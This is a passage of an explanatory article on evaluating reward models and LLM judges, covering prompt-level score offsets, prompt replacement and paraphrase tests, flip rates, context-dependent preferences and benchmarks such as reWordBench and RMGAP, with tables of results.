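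The added amount matters when scores are compared across prompts. Developers often make this comparison when they filter a large collection of answers and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. Suppose two answers to the armed robbery prompt score 2.0 and 1.0, two answers to a soup prompt score 1.5 and 0.2, and a developer keeps the best half. The developer then keeps one answer to each prompt. Adding 2 to both soup scores makes them 3.5 and 2.2, so the developer keeps both soup answers and neither of the others, although the order within each prompt has not changed.

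A fixed cut-off score has the same weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Both are predecessors of the NVIDIA preference dataset described earlier. For five of six reward models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of their HelpSteer data kept 46 to 60 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

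### Selecting answers across prompts

Poolwise measures how well a reward model does at this kind of filtering. The evaluator pools $N$ answers to many prompts, keeps the $K$ answers with the highest scores, and averages independent quality ratings $u_i$ over the kept set $S_q$:

$$U_q = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in S_q} u_i, \qquad K = \text{round}(qN)$$

The main analysis keeps a share $q$ of 30 percent, or 454 of the 1,512 answers (four for each of 378 HelpSteer prompts). The kept answers have a mean helpfulness of 2.83 when selected at random and 3.73 when sorted by the human ratings. Sorting by the six main reward models gives means of 3.20 to 3.33.

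Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then took out each prompt's general score level. Two small language models wrote twelve extra answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers subtracted the mean of those scores from the scores of the four original answers. Subtracting a prompt's mean is just one choice of $c(x)$, so it can't change any ranking within a prompt. It did change which answers survived the filter:

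| Reward model | Share of kept answers replaced | Mean rating of answers taken out | Mean rating of answers brought in | Change in mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
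| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings. For the first reward model, it is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. This loss is about three quarters of the gain its raw scores had made over random selection, yet its pairwise accuracy does not change.

The subtraction does harm because some HelpSteer prompts received better answers than others. Differences between prompts account for about 26 percent of the variation in the human ratings, and the raw scores partly reflected those differences. After the subtraction, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers.

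The subtraction also hurt selection outside HelpSteer. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, it lowered the pass rate of the kept answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. The effect was weaker on news summaries, where five of the six kept summaries that covered less of the important content, and one of those five losses could be due to chance. On HelpSteer, the answers selected by the two LLM judges scored lower with the subtraction, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

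A prompt's score level is not always worth keeping. Average human ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ between prompts, but between-prompt differences make up 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six reward models' scores. Nearly all the released reward models and judges in the study also scored answers to longer prompts lower, while the human ratings barely differed. The loss from the subtraction also depends on which models wrote the extra answers. When six answers from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, replaced the original twelve, the DPA model lost only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A better-rated selection also has no proven practical benefit. In a preliminary comparison, language models trained on the raw selection and on the adjusted one did equally well.

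Training on ratings instead of pairs can pin down the level of each prompt. If $e_j$ is the score minus the rating for answer $j$, and bars denote averages over the $n$ answers to one prompt, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

The sum on the right measures errors in the differences between answers. The final term compares the prompt's average score $\bar{r}$ with its average rating $\bar{h}$, and it is the only place where $c(x)$ makes a difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with this final term, without it, and with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and tested them on 1,123 new prompts:

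| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter version | Pairwise accuracy | Mean helpfulness of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average ratings | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Shuffled average ratings | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| No term for the average | 76.1% | 3.23 |

A developer who chose by pairwise accuracy would pick the version without the term and get answers rated 0.12 points lower (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.16). The correct averages did better in all five matched training runs, and again in a smaller version of the experiment. The choice of measure mattered less among existing reward models. Picking one of nine by the quality of the answers it selected, instead of by its pairwise accuracy, raised ratings by 0.04 points, and the gain disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating.

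### Removing the prompt

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models' scores for solutions to mathematics problems change when part of the input is deleted. Each score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question. The team scored every solution with its question, then again after deleting either the question, the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything but the final answer.

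Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most. Deleting the question also changed the ranking of solutions to the same question least. The ranking has to be checked separately because a change that shifts every solution's score equally, such as a change in $c(x)$, doesn't affect their order. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models score solutions on their coherence and rely little on understanding the problem.

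A good reply to this is that a full solution often contains most of the question. If a solution begins "12 boxes hold 8 apples each, so there are 96 apples", a teacher could mark the arithmetic without seeing the problem. Most of the information was therefore still in the input after the question was deleted. A solution with half its steps missing is worse, so its score should change. A more informative test would delete the question when only the final answer is left, since "96" could answer many questions. The experiments don't include that combination.

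The team also measured how much the deletions lowered accuracy when a reward model selects the best of several solutions. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four mathematics tests. In the middle column, a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote 16 solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose among them. In the right-hand column, a weak 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose among them.

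| What the reward model received | Strong mathematics model | Weak general model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

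Selection adds only 2.1 points for the strong model, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little there. For the weak model it adds 10.4 points, and deleting the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, as much as deleting half the solution does. The conclusion that the question matters little therefore fits only the middle column.

Neither column covers ordinary conversation, where the reward model has to judge whether an answer suits the request. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested something close to deleting the prompt in that setting by replacing every prompt with the same uninformative instruction, such as "Please respond." Under the original HelpSteer prompts, an answer that people rated one standard deviation higher than another answer to the same prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher. Under the fixed instruction, this difference fell to between −0.19 and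 0.21, so most or all of the agreement with people was gone. Part of the fall may come from the mismatch between instruction and answer, since a detailed answer about tax law is a strange reply to "Please respond." In conversations with several turns, keeping only the user's last message also moved the final answer's score, by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations on average, depending on the reward model or judge.

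When the same fixed instruction replaced every prompt, answers written for the same original prompt still had similar scores, presumably because they share a topic and a style. This clustering came largely from the answers, so large differences in average score between prompts don't prove that a reward model uses the prompts. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating dropped from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores' information about which prompts had good answers depended on the prompt text.

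### Replacing the prompt

When the prompt is deleted, the answer still supplies some of the missing information, but a wrong prompt contradicts the answer. In the table of mathematics results, the weak model's selected solutions were no better than unselected ones when the reward model received another problem's question. Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers in a question without changing its solution, which changed scores more than deleting the question did, especially on simple word problems. The reward models evidently compare the question with the solution when both are present.

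Poolwise makes a graded series out of such replacements. Each HelpSteer2 answer receives a score under its own prompt and then under

- a fixed generic instruction;
- four unrelated prompts drawn at random, and another four of about the same length as the original;
- the most similar prompts elsewhere in the dataset, judged by shared words or by an automatic measure of meaning;
- three prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something else on a related subject;
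- three paraphrases of the original.

The table gives the average fall in score for unrelated prompts and related tasks, in standard deviations of the original scores. The last column shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of paraphrase.

| Reward model | Unrelated prompt | Related task | Variation due to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 3% |
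| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 2% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 1% |

Replacing an answer's prompt with an unrelated one lowered its score by more than three standard deviations with five of the six reward models. The drop was only a third as large with Tulu, but it was consistent. The original prompt still gave a higher score than all four unrelated prompts 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. When the new prompt was a sub-question of the original, scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the original prompt gave the higher score for only 69 to 79 percent of answers. Some of this weaker effect is appropriate, since an answer to a whole question usually answers its parts.

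A score offset $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt can distort these penalties. If $x'$ is the replacement prompt, the offset changes the measured fall in score, $r(x,y) - r(x',y)$, by $c(x) - c(x')$. With random replacements this difference mostly averages out, because any prompt is about as likely to be the replacement as the original. It may not average out when a language model writes the replacements, since its prompts may differ systematically from real ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by scoring one polite stock reply under the original prompts and under the related tasks. For five of seven reward models, the original prompt beat all three related tasks about 25 percent of the time, as chance would predict. For DPA and Skywork-Reward-Llama it did so 43 and 47 percent of the time, so part of their related-task penalty does not depend on the answer.

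Input formatting can also distort the result. Leaving out the marker that normally ends the input text reduced the penalty for unrelated prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main reward models that use one. If a reward model seems to ignore the prompt, an evaluator should first check that the input has the format used in training.

A large penalty for wrong prompts shows that the reward model detects when an answer doesn't match its prompt, but not that it can tell which relevant answers are good. A crude check for shared vocabulary would also penalise unrelated prompts. In the HelpSteer selection test, the reward model with the largest penalty did not select the best answers.

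### Rewording the prompt and counting flips

Paraphrasing a prompt changed the scores much less than replacing it with an unrelated one. Even the 5 percent of variation for Skywork-Reward-Llama corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 for an unrelated prompt. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a larger one judged that 90 percent of them preserved the task. However, about a tenth of the prompts, mostly long ones, had no usable paraphrase, so the result applies best to short prompts.

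Small shifts in scores can still change the verdict on which answer is better, because many pairs of answers have close scores. For Skywork-Reward-Llama, about 45 percent of the variation in scores lies between prompts and can't affect a comparison of answers to the same prompt. Paraphrasing accounts for 5 of the remaining 55 percentage points. If a paraphrase moves both answers' scores by the same amount, no verdict changes. If it moves them independently, the score gaps under two wordings correlate at 50/55, or 0.91, and about 14 percent of verdicts would differ, by a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores. Score stability alone can't show which case holds. Zhou and Li test the verdicts directly by pairing the same four answers with each paraphrase of a prompt.

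The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred answer changes after a rewording. Let $L$ be the share of pairs that the reward model gets right before the change and wrong after it, and $G$ the share it gets wrong before and right after. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = L + G \qquad\qquad \text{change in pairwise accuracy} = G - L$$

Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording the prompts changes which pairs a reward model gets right. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the rewording makes 12 of those wrong and 12 of the other 20 right. Accuracy stays at 80 percent, but the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's preference changes, is 24 percent.

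Published accuracies for two wordings of a prompt limit what the flip rate between them can be. The flip rate must be at least as large as the change in accuracy, and it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every flipped pair is wrong under exactly one wording. If accuracy is 90 percent under both wordings, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Computing it exactly requires the individual verdicts but not labels, so an evaluator can measure it on pairs that nobody has annotated.

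### Accuracy on altered test items

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 alterations to items from RewardBench and compared accuracy before and after. They designed each alteration so that the better answer should stay the better one. Eight alterations change only the prompt and five change only the answers. The others, including the paraphrases and typing errors, change all the texts together. Here are some of the results for three of the ten reward models they tested:

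| Alteration | Text altered | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer quoted above the prompt, with a request to ignore it | Prompt | 91 → 82% | 87 → 44% | 92 → 83% |
| Prompt in Rot-13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places | Prompt | 91 → 66% | 87 → 65% | 92 → 68% |
| Prompt wrapped in a story about an amoral chatbot that never refuses | Prompt | 91 → 90% | 87 → 75% | 87 → 32% |
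| Ten quotation marks on each side of each text | Both | 91 → 92% | 87 → 86% | 92 → 91% |
| One word deleted from each text | Both | 91 → 89% | 85 → 85% | 88 → 86% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Both | 91 → 75% | 85 → 73% | 88 → 80% |
| Formats of right and wrong mathematics answers swapped | Answers | 95 → 73% | 98 → 91% | 94 → 95% |
| Each line of correct code marked "bad" and of faulty code "good" | Answers | 93 → 22% | 86 → 15% | 96 → 56% |

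(The starting figures differ because each alteration applies to different items.)

Only the changes to the prompt alone directly test how much the scores depend on the prompt, and not all of them test wording. The coded prompt tests whether the reward model can decode it. A model that can't decode it effectively has no prompt, so the 65 to 68 percent in that row may show how well these reward models do on RewardBench from the answers alone. Quoting an answer in the prompt is a purer test, because the user's request stays readable and unchanged. URM's fall to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing, suggests that it penalises an answer that repeats text from the prompt.

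The fall under paraphrasing probably isn't strong evidence that scores depend on the prompt's wording, because most of the loss most likely comes from rewriting the answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama lost 16 points under paraphrasing, but its scores barely moved in Poolwise, where only the prompt changed. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ. A paraphrase can blur the detail that made one answer better, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand. If the rewriting removed the reason for the label, a changed ranking may not be a mistake.

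The mathematics row confirms the earlier suspicion that RewardBench's right answers appear in a typeset box and its wrong ones under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork-Reward-Llama lost 22 points and InternLM2 lost none, so Skywork-Reward-Llama had been relying partly on the box.

Some changes to the text raised accuracy. Appending empty phrases such as "and true is true" to every text raised the accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71 to 83 percent. At least 12 percent of its verdicts must have flipped in response to phrases that add no information, so the gain isn't an improvement in judgment. An evaluator who looked only for drops in accuracy would have missed this sensitivity.

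The alterations also changed the rankings, and the scalar reward model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28. The leading scores were within about a point of each other to begin with, so some of these changes mean little. The table shows larger differences. On the quoted-answer test, URM goes from 4 points behind Skywork-Reward-Llama to 38 points behind, which matters to a developer whose users paste earlier replies into their prompts.

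### Whether a loss exceeds chance

A fall of one or two points needs a statistical test, unlike a fall from 87 to 44 percent over thousands of pairs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to check whether a given kind of change lowers a reward model's performance by more than chance would.

The simplest test of this sort uses only the flipped pairs. If a rewording has no systematic effect on accuracy, each flip is as likely to correct a verdict as to spoil one. Suppose that, out of 500 pairs, a rewording spoils 15 verdicts and corrects 3. Accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points, and tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 percent of the time. If the rewording spoils 30 and corrects 18, accuracy falls by the same amount, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. The reward model is less stable in the second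 case, but the evidence that rewording lowers its accuracy is weaker. Publishing both counts lets readers see this difference.

The coin-toss calculation treats the pairs as independent. If several pairs share a prompt, or an evaluator tries three paraphrases of each, the evaluator should resample whole prompts instead. Testing many alterations also produces false positives. Testing 28 alterations on ten reward models takes 280 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 14 would look significant even if no alteration had any effect.

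### Training for stability

Wu and colleagues also tried to train the sensitivity away. They had a language model paraphrase each answer $y$ in the HelpSteer2 training data to give $\tilde{y}$, and added a term that penalises any difference between the two scores:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha$, which the team set to 10, determines how much stability counts. Both scores use the same prompt $x$, so the method teaches stability when the answer is reworded. They also tried paraphrasing prompts, but this worked less well in early experiments.

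| RewardBench section | Ordinary training, original → altered items | With the stability term, original → altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

The loss from alterations fell by about half in the two chat sections and by less in the others. It also fell for alterations quite unlike paraphrases, such as quoting an answer in the prompt. However, the more stable reward model scored 2 to 6 points lower on the original items. In the Safety section, it did worse on both the original and the altered items, and its loss was smaller only because it started from a lower score.

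Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less than the stability term in every section. To test whether the stabler reward model was more useful in practice, Wu and colleagues used it and the ordinarily trained one to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. An LLM judge preferred the stabler model's choices in up to 59 percent of comparisons, and still favoured them when the two answers had almost the same length. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so some of that preference may be for its own style, and the experiment used no human judges who could settle this.

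## Adding context that should change the preferred answer

A reward model or judge can give the same verdict under every wording of a prompt and still be wrong, because the prompt may not include who is asking. "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" could come from a schoolchild or a pharmacist. Suppose 60 percent of askers are beginners and 40 percent are experts, and that 90 percent of the beginners prefer a plain answer while 80 percent of the experts prefer a technical one. The plain answer then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 percent of the time. Given only the prompt, a judge is right most often if it always picks the plain answer, but it is then right for only 20 percent of the experts. With the asker's expertise added as context, the judge could be right 86 percent of the time.

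A rewording test can't detect this loss, because every paraphrase leaves out the same information, so an evaluator needs a context test.

### Follow-up questions as context

Prompts that leave out something important are common in benchmarks. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,580 prompts from five test sets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o classed 76 percent of them as open-ended, 19 percent as subjective and 18 percent as incomplete, with some prompts in more than one class. An open-ended prompt doesn't necessarily need more context, so a more useful figure is the 53 percent of prompts (1,881) for which three language models all judged context necessary.

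The team represents context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up question might be whether the user has high blood pressure, and the answer might be yes. Language models wrote the questions and a set of possible answers to each. The team kept a question only if all three models rated it important, and GPT-4o then picked one answer per question so that the answers were consistent with each other. Each prompt has about nine questions on average, and the answers describe an imaginary user. Human annotators checked the material for 154 prompts and considered about 76 percent of the questions important, so some of the context probably matters little to real users.

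Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings:

- **No context.** The candidates and the evaluators see only the prompt.
- **Context for the evaluator only.** The candidates answer the bare prompt, but the evaluators also see the follow-up questions and answers.
- **Context for both.** The candidates see the context before they answer, and the evaluators see it too.

Only the second setting isolates the evaluator's response to context. The third also depends on how well each candidate uses it.

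### What happened to the win rates

The candidates were three pairs of neighbouring models in Chatbot Arena's ranking at the time. In each setting, three people judged each of 100 prompts per pair, and five LLMs from outside the pair judged the full set. The team used the majority verdict and dropped prompts without one. The table gives the first model's win rate, recalculated from the published wins and ties, counting a tie as half a win.

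| Candidate and opponent | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluator only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 46% | 45% | 60% |
| | LLM judges | 43% | 54% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | People | 61% | 55% | 66% |
| | LLM judges | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| | LLM judges | 58% | 47% | 64% |

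When only the LLM judges saw the context, the leader changed in all three pairs, although Claude's original lead was only 0.3 points. When only the human evaluators saw it, the leader stayed the same in every pair. The human results reversed in two pairs only after the candidate models had also seen the context and written new answers. The human results therefore support the claim that context changes which model does better, but offer little evidence that it changes which of the same two answers people prefer.

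The human figures are also imprecise. Each is based on 80 to 93 prompts, so its margin of error is about 10 points, and the margin for the difference between two settings is about 14. The two reversals, of 14 and 15 points, are at the edge of what chance could produce. A real shift of 5 or 10 points in the evaluator-only setting could easily have gone unnoticed. The LLM judges' margins of error are only about 2 points.

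However, adding context also changed the LLM judges' instructions. Instead of just choosing the better answer, they had to check whether each answer incorporated each follow-up reply, then choose the one that incorporated more. Their tie rate fell from between 5 and 8 percent to less than 1 percent. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that these explicit checks magnify small differences between answers. Human evaluators also went through the list, but then gave an overall preference, and they called more ties when both candidates had seen the context. To separate the effect of the context from that of the instructions, an evaluator could add the context but still ask only which answer is better.

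The paper also reports that context increased agreement between evaluators. For Claude and Llama, agreement among people rose from 65.99 percent to 71.33 percent with context for the evaluator and 74.67 percent with context for both. These figures are the average share of evaluators who chose the majority verdict on a prompt, not win rates. Three people choosing at random would score 75 percent on this measure if they never called a tie, and 63 percent if they called one a third of the time, so the human figures are not far from chance. Only one of the six increases among people was statistically significant. All six increases among the LLM judges were significant, but those judges had a shared checklist, which makes agreement easier.

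An answer written without context can still suit some readers better than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different readers, and it gave higher ratings for people with a basic understanding than for experts, and for Western readers than for others. It also rated the answers as better suited to readers with middle and high incomes. The income result is weak because Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 for income, compared with 0.53 for culture and 0.65 for age.

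### Later tests with user profiles

Newer models have replaced all six candidates, so the win rates are mainly of historical interest. The closest later tests measure safety ratings instead of win rates. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7 for a generic user, and again for a particular user whose profile a professional in the field had written. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

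This supports the idea that a judge without context can misjudge a fixed answer. It doesn't show that context changes which candidate ranks first, because ratings fell for all three and their order could have stayed the same. The size of the fall also depends on ratings from o3, which the team did not validate against human experts. In a second experiment, the team added up to five facts about the user to the prompt so that the candidates could adapt their answers. This didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts most relevant to safety.

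*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies the same idea to real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The study scores each reply on its own, then again with health information the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share of high-risk replies was 1.35 to 1.64 times as high with that information. However, 5.6 to 9.9 percent of the replies rated high-risk without it became low-risk, typically because the user wasn't exposed to the supposed danger.

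Any extra text might change a judge's verdict, so a context test needs a control that adds irrelevant information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes one. Irrelevant context hardly affected how well most judges classified requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Relevant context consistently helped on one of the paper's two datasets but had no significant effect on the other.

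### Four answers, each with its own prompt

RMGAP, the test set with the armed robbery item, combines a context test with a rewording test and applies both to reward models. It has 1,097 items: 397 from general chat, 253 from writing, 225 from reasoning and 222 from safety. Zhou and Li built each item in four steps:

1. They took a prompt from a public benchmark and assigned it four style profiles. A profile sets formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and coherence, each on a five-level scale, and any two profiles differ by at least eight levels in total.
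2. A language model wrote an answer in each style.
3. A language model read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation that suited that answer without naming its style.
4. A language model paraphrased each new prompt twice.

Mathematics and code answers also had to pass a correctness check, so those items differ in style and not in whether the solution works.

Unlike on ordinary test sets, a reward model can't beat chance here by preferring answers that are good in general. A model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order gets exactly 50 percent of the pairs right, as it would with two answers, and picks the right answer from all four for exactly 25 percent of the prompts. Any score above these must come from using the prompt.

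The pairwise accuracy also puts limits on how often a reward model adapts. Each pair of answers appears under two prompts that call for opposite verdicts. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model switches correctly between the prompts, and $w$ the share on which it switches the wrong way round. On the remaining pairs it makes the same choice twice and is right once, so

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = a + \frac{1 - a - w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - w}{2}$$

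The best reward model's accuracy was 69.97 percent, so $a - w$ is about 40 points. The model therefore adapted correctly on between about 40 and 70 percent of the pairs, and the figure is near 40 percent if it rarely switched the wrong way.

### Accuracy and consistency together

Ranking consistency is the share of prompt groups, each consisting of a tailored prompt and its two paraphrases, for which the reward model puts all four answers in the same order under all three wordings. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model separately for each way of using it as a judge. Here are some of the results, with two theoretical cases for comparison:

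| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scored by its probability of writing "YES" to whether an answer is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
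| DeepSeek-V3.2, marking each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Two implicit reward models | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Fixed order that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The two implicit reward models look as good as Skywork if we measure only consistency, but their accuracy is only about 5 points above that of a model that ignores the prompt. Qwen3-235B is about as accurate as Skywork, yet it usually changes its ranking when someone rephrases the request.

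Adapting slightly to added context can make a reward model less consistent than not adapting at all. Suppose a model scores the casual answer about armed robbery 1 point above the formal one by default. If a request for a legal definition shifts the gap by 0.5 points towards the formal answer, the casual answer still leads by 0.5, so the preference is wrong, but a paraphrase that moves the gap by 0.3 won't change it. If the request shifts the gap by 1.2 points, the formal answer correctly leads, but only by 0.2, so the same paraphrase can reverse the preference. With a shift of 2 points, the formal answer leads by 1 point and the paraphrase can't reverse it. A model can therefore, in principle, be both accurate and consistent. Skywork had the highest pairwise accuracy and came close to the highest consistency of any model, which was about 60 percent.

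A consistency of 58 percent is less bad than it sounds, because one swap between the third and fourth answers counts as a failure even though it wouldn't affect which answer a user sees. If a reward model kept each of the three neighbouring pairs in order under all the wordings 83 percent of the time, and the pairs were independent, it would keep the whole ranking only 57 percent of the time. Knowing how often the top answer stays the same would be useful.

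Paraphrasing may not be the only cause of the very low consistency of the judges that rank all four answers. Zhou and Li shuffle the answers before each ranking to limit position bias. If each wording got its own shuffle, a judge could change its ranking because the answers were in a different order. Repeating the same prompt with different shuffles would show how much of the inconsistency comes from answer order.

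Judges that score answers separately can give both the same score, and ties count as errors here. This probably explains some of their low accuracy, including Llama-3.1-8B's pairwise accuracy of only 30 percent. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether LLM judges can recognise appropriate use of a user's history, shows how large this effect can be. Judges were right 89.0 percent of the time when they compared two answers directly. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they gave the better answer a higher score in only 63.0 percent of pairs, but most of the rest were ties (35.9 percent of all pairs), and they scored the worse answer higher in only about 1 percent.

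### Where the labels come from

In RMGAP, a language model wrote each prompt to suit one answer, and that answer was labelled correct without any user choosing it. This method can label thousands of prompts cheaply, but some of the labels are debatable. In the armed robbery item, the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the answer labelled correct adds that the crime "typically entails aggravated assault and/or battery", a dubious addition to a definition. Another formal answer in the same item names the elements of the offence: a weapon or threat, intent, and the taking of property. A lawyer might well prefer this answer, despite its length, but a reward model that scored it above the labelled answer would be marked wrong.

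The paraphrases can also change more than the wording. One prompt in that item begins "Hey, could you explain" and suits an informal answer. Its paraphrases begin "Please describe", which removes a hint about the tone the user wants. A reward model that then ranked a more formal answer higher would count as inconsistent, although the change might be sensible.

Two LLM reviewers checked the items, and a third settled disagreements. The prompts had to average at least 7 out of 10 for how well they favoured the intended answer, so one weak prompt could pass alongside three strong ones. One reviewer was DeepSeek-V3.2, which Zhou and Li also tested as a judge, so it may have scored better because it helped select the items. The manual inspection of a fifth of the items can catch broken ones, but it doesn't measure how often people would pick the intended answer. The best reward model is close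 to human performance if people would pick that answer in 75 percent of the pairs, but far behind if they would pick it in 95 percent.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used more human checking. A language model wrote one answer to meet a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them, and annotators rated both answers in all 2,830 pairs. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 72 to 76 percent accuracy, depending on the subject. But the reward models in this test were given no information about the user beyond the question. They could beat guessing because the preferred answers were also somewhat better in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. The accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the models adapt to the user. RMGAP controls for general quality by reversing the preference.

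When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the input, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate trained model first turned the history into explicit criteria for the current question. A likely reason is that ordinary reward models are not trained on such histories and have to infer what an old question implies about a new one.

Even a reward model trained to use a person's history may use it wrongly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested reward models that receive a user's earlier choices between pairs of answers. When they reversed the labels in that history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes, 86 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised accuracy on the training data for one dataset from about 50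 percent to over 97 percent. The team suggests that the models relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked. Because the gain was measured on training data, the history may also have helped the models recognise users whose preferences they had memorised.

One way to fix a reward model that ignores context is to train it on examples where a change in context reverses the preferred answer. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduces datasets of this kind and reports that existing preference models generally benefited from context but sometimes ignored it. Training on these datasets greatly improved their use of context. Developers who try this should also check that the model's preferences stay consistent when the wording is paraphrased, because the model can learn to change its preference in response to irrelevant wording.

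## How the wording of judging instructions and test items changes verdicts

The people and LLM judges who label preference datasets follow judging instructions, and different wording might have produced different labels. Testing for this takes more care than testing a scalar reward model, because people and LLM judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, while a scalar reward model returns the same score each time.

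### Repeating an item before rewording it

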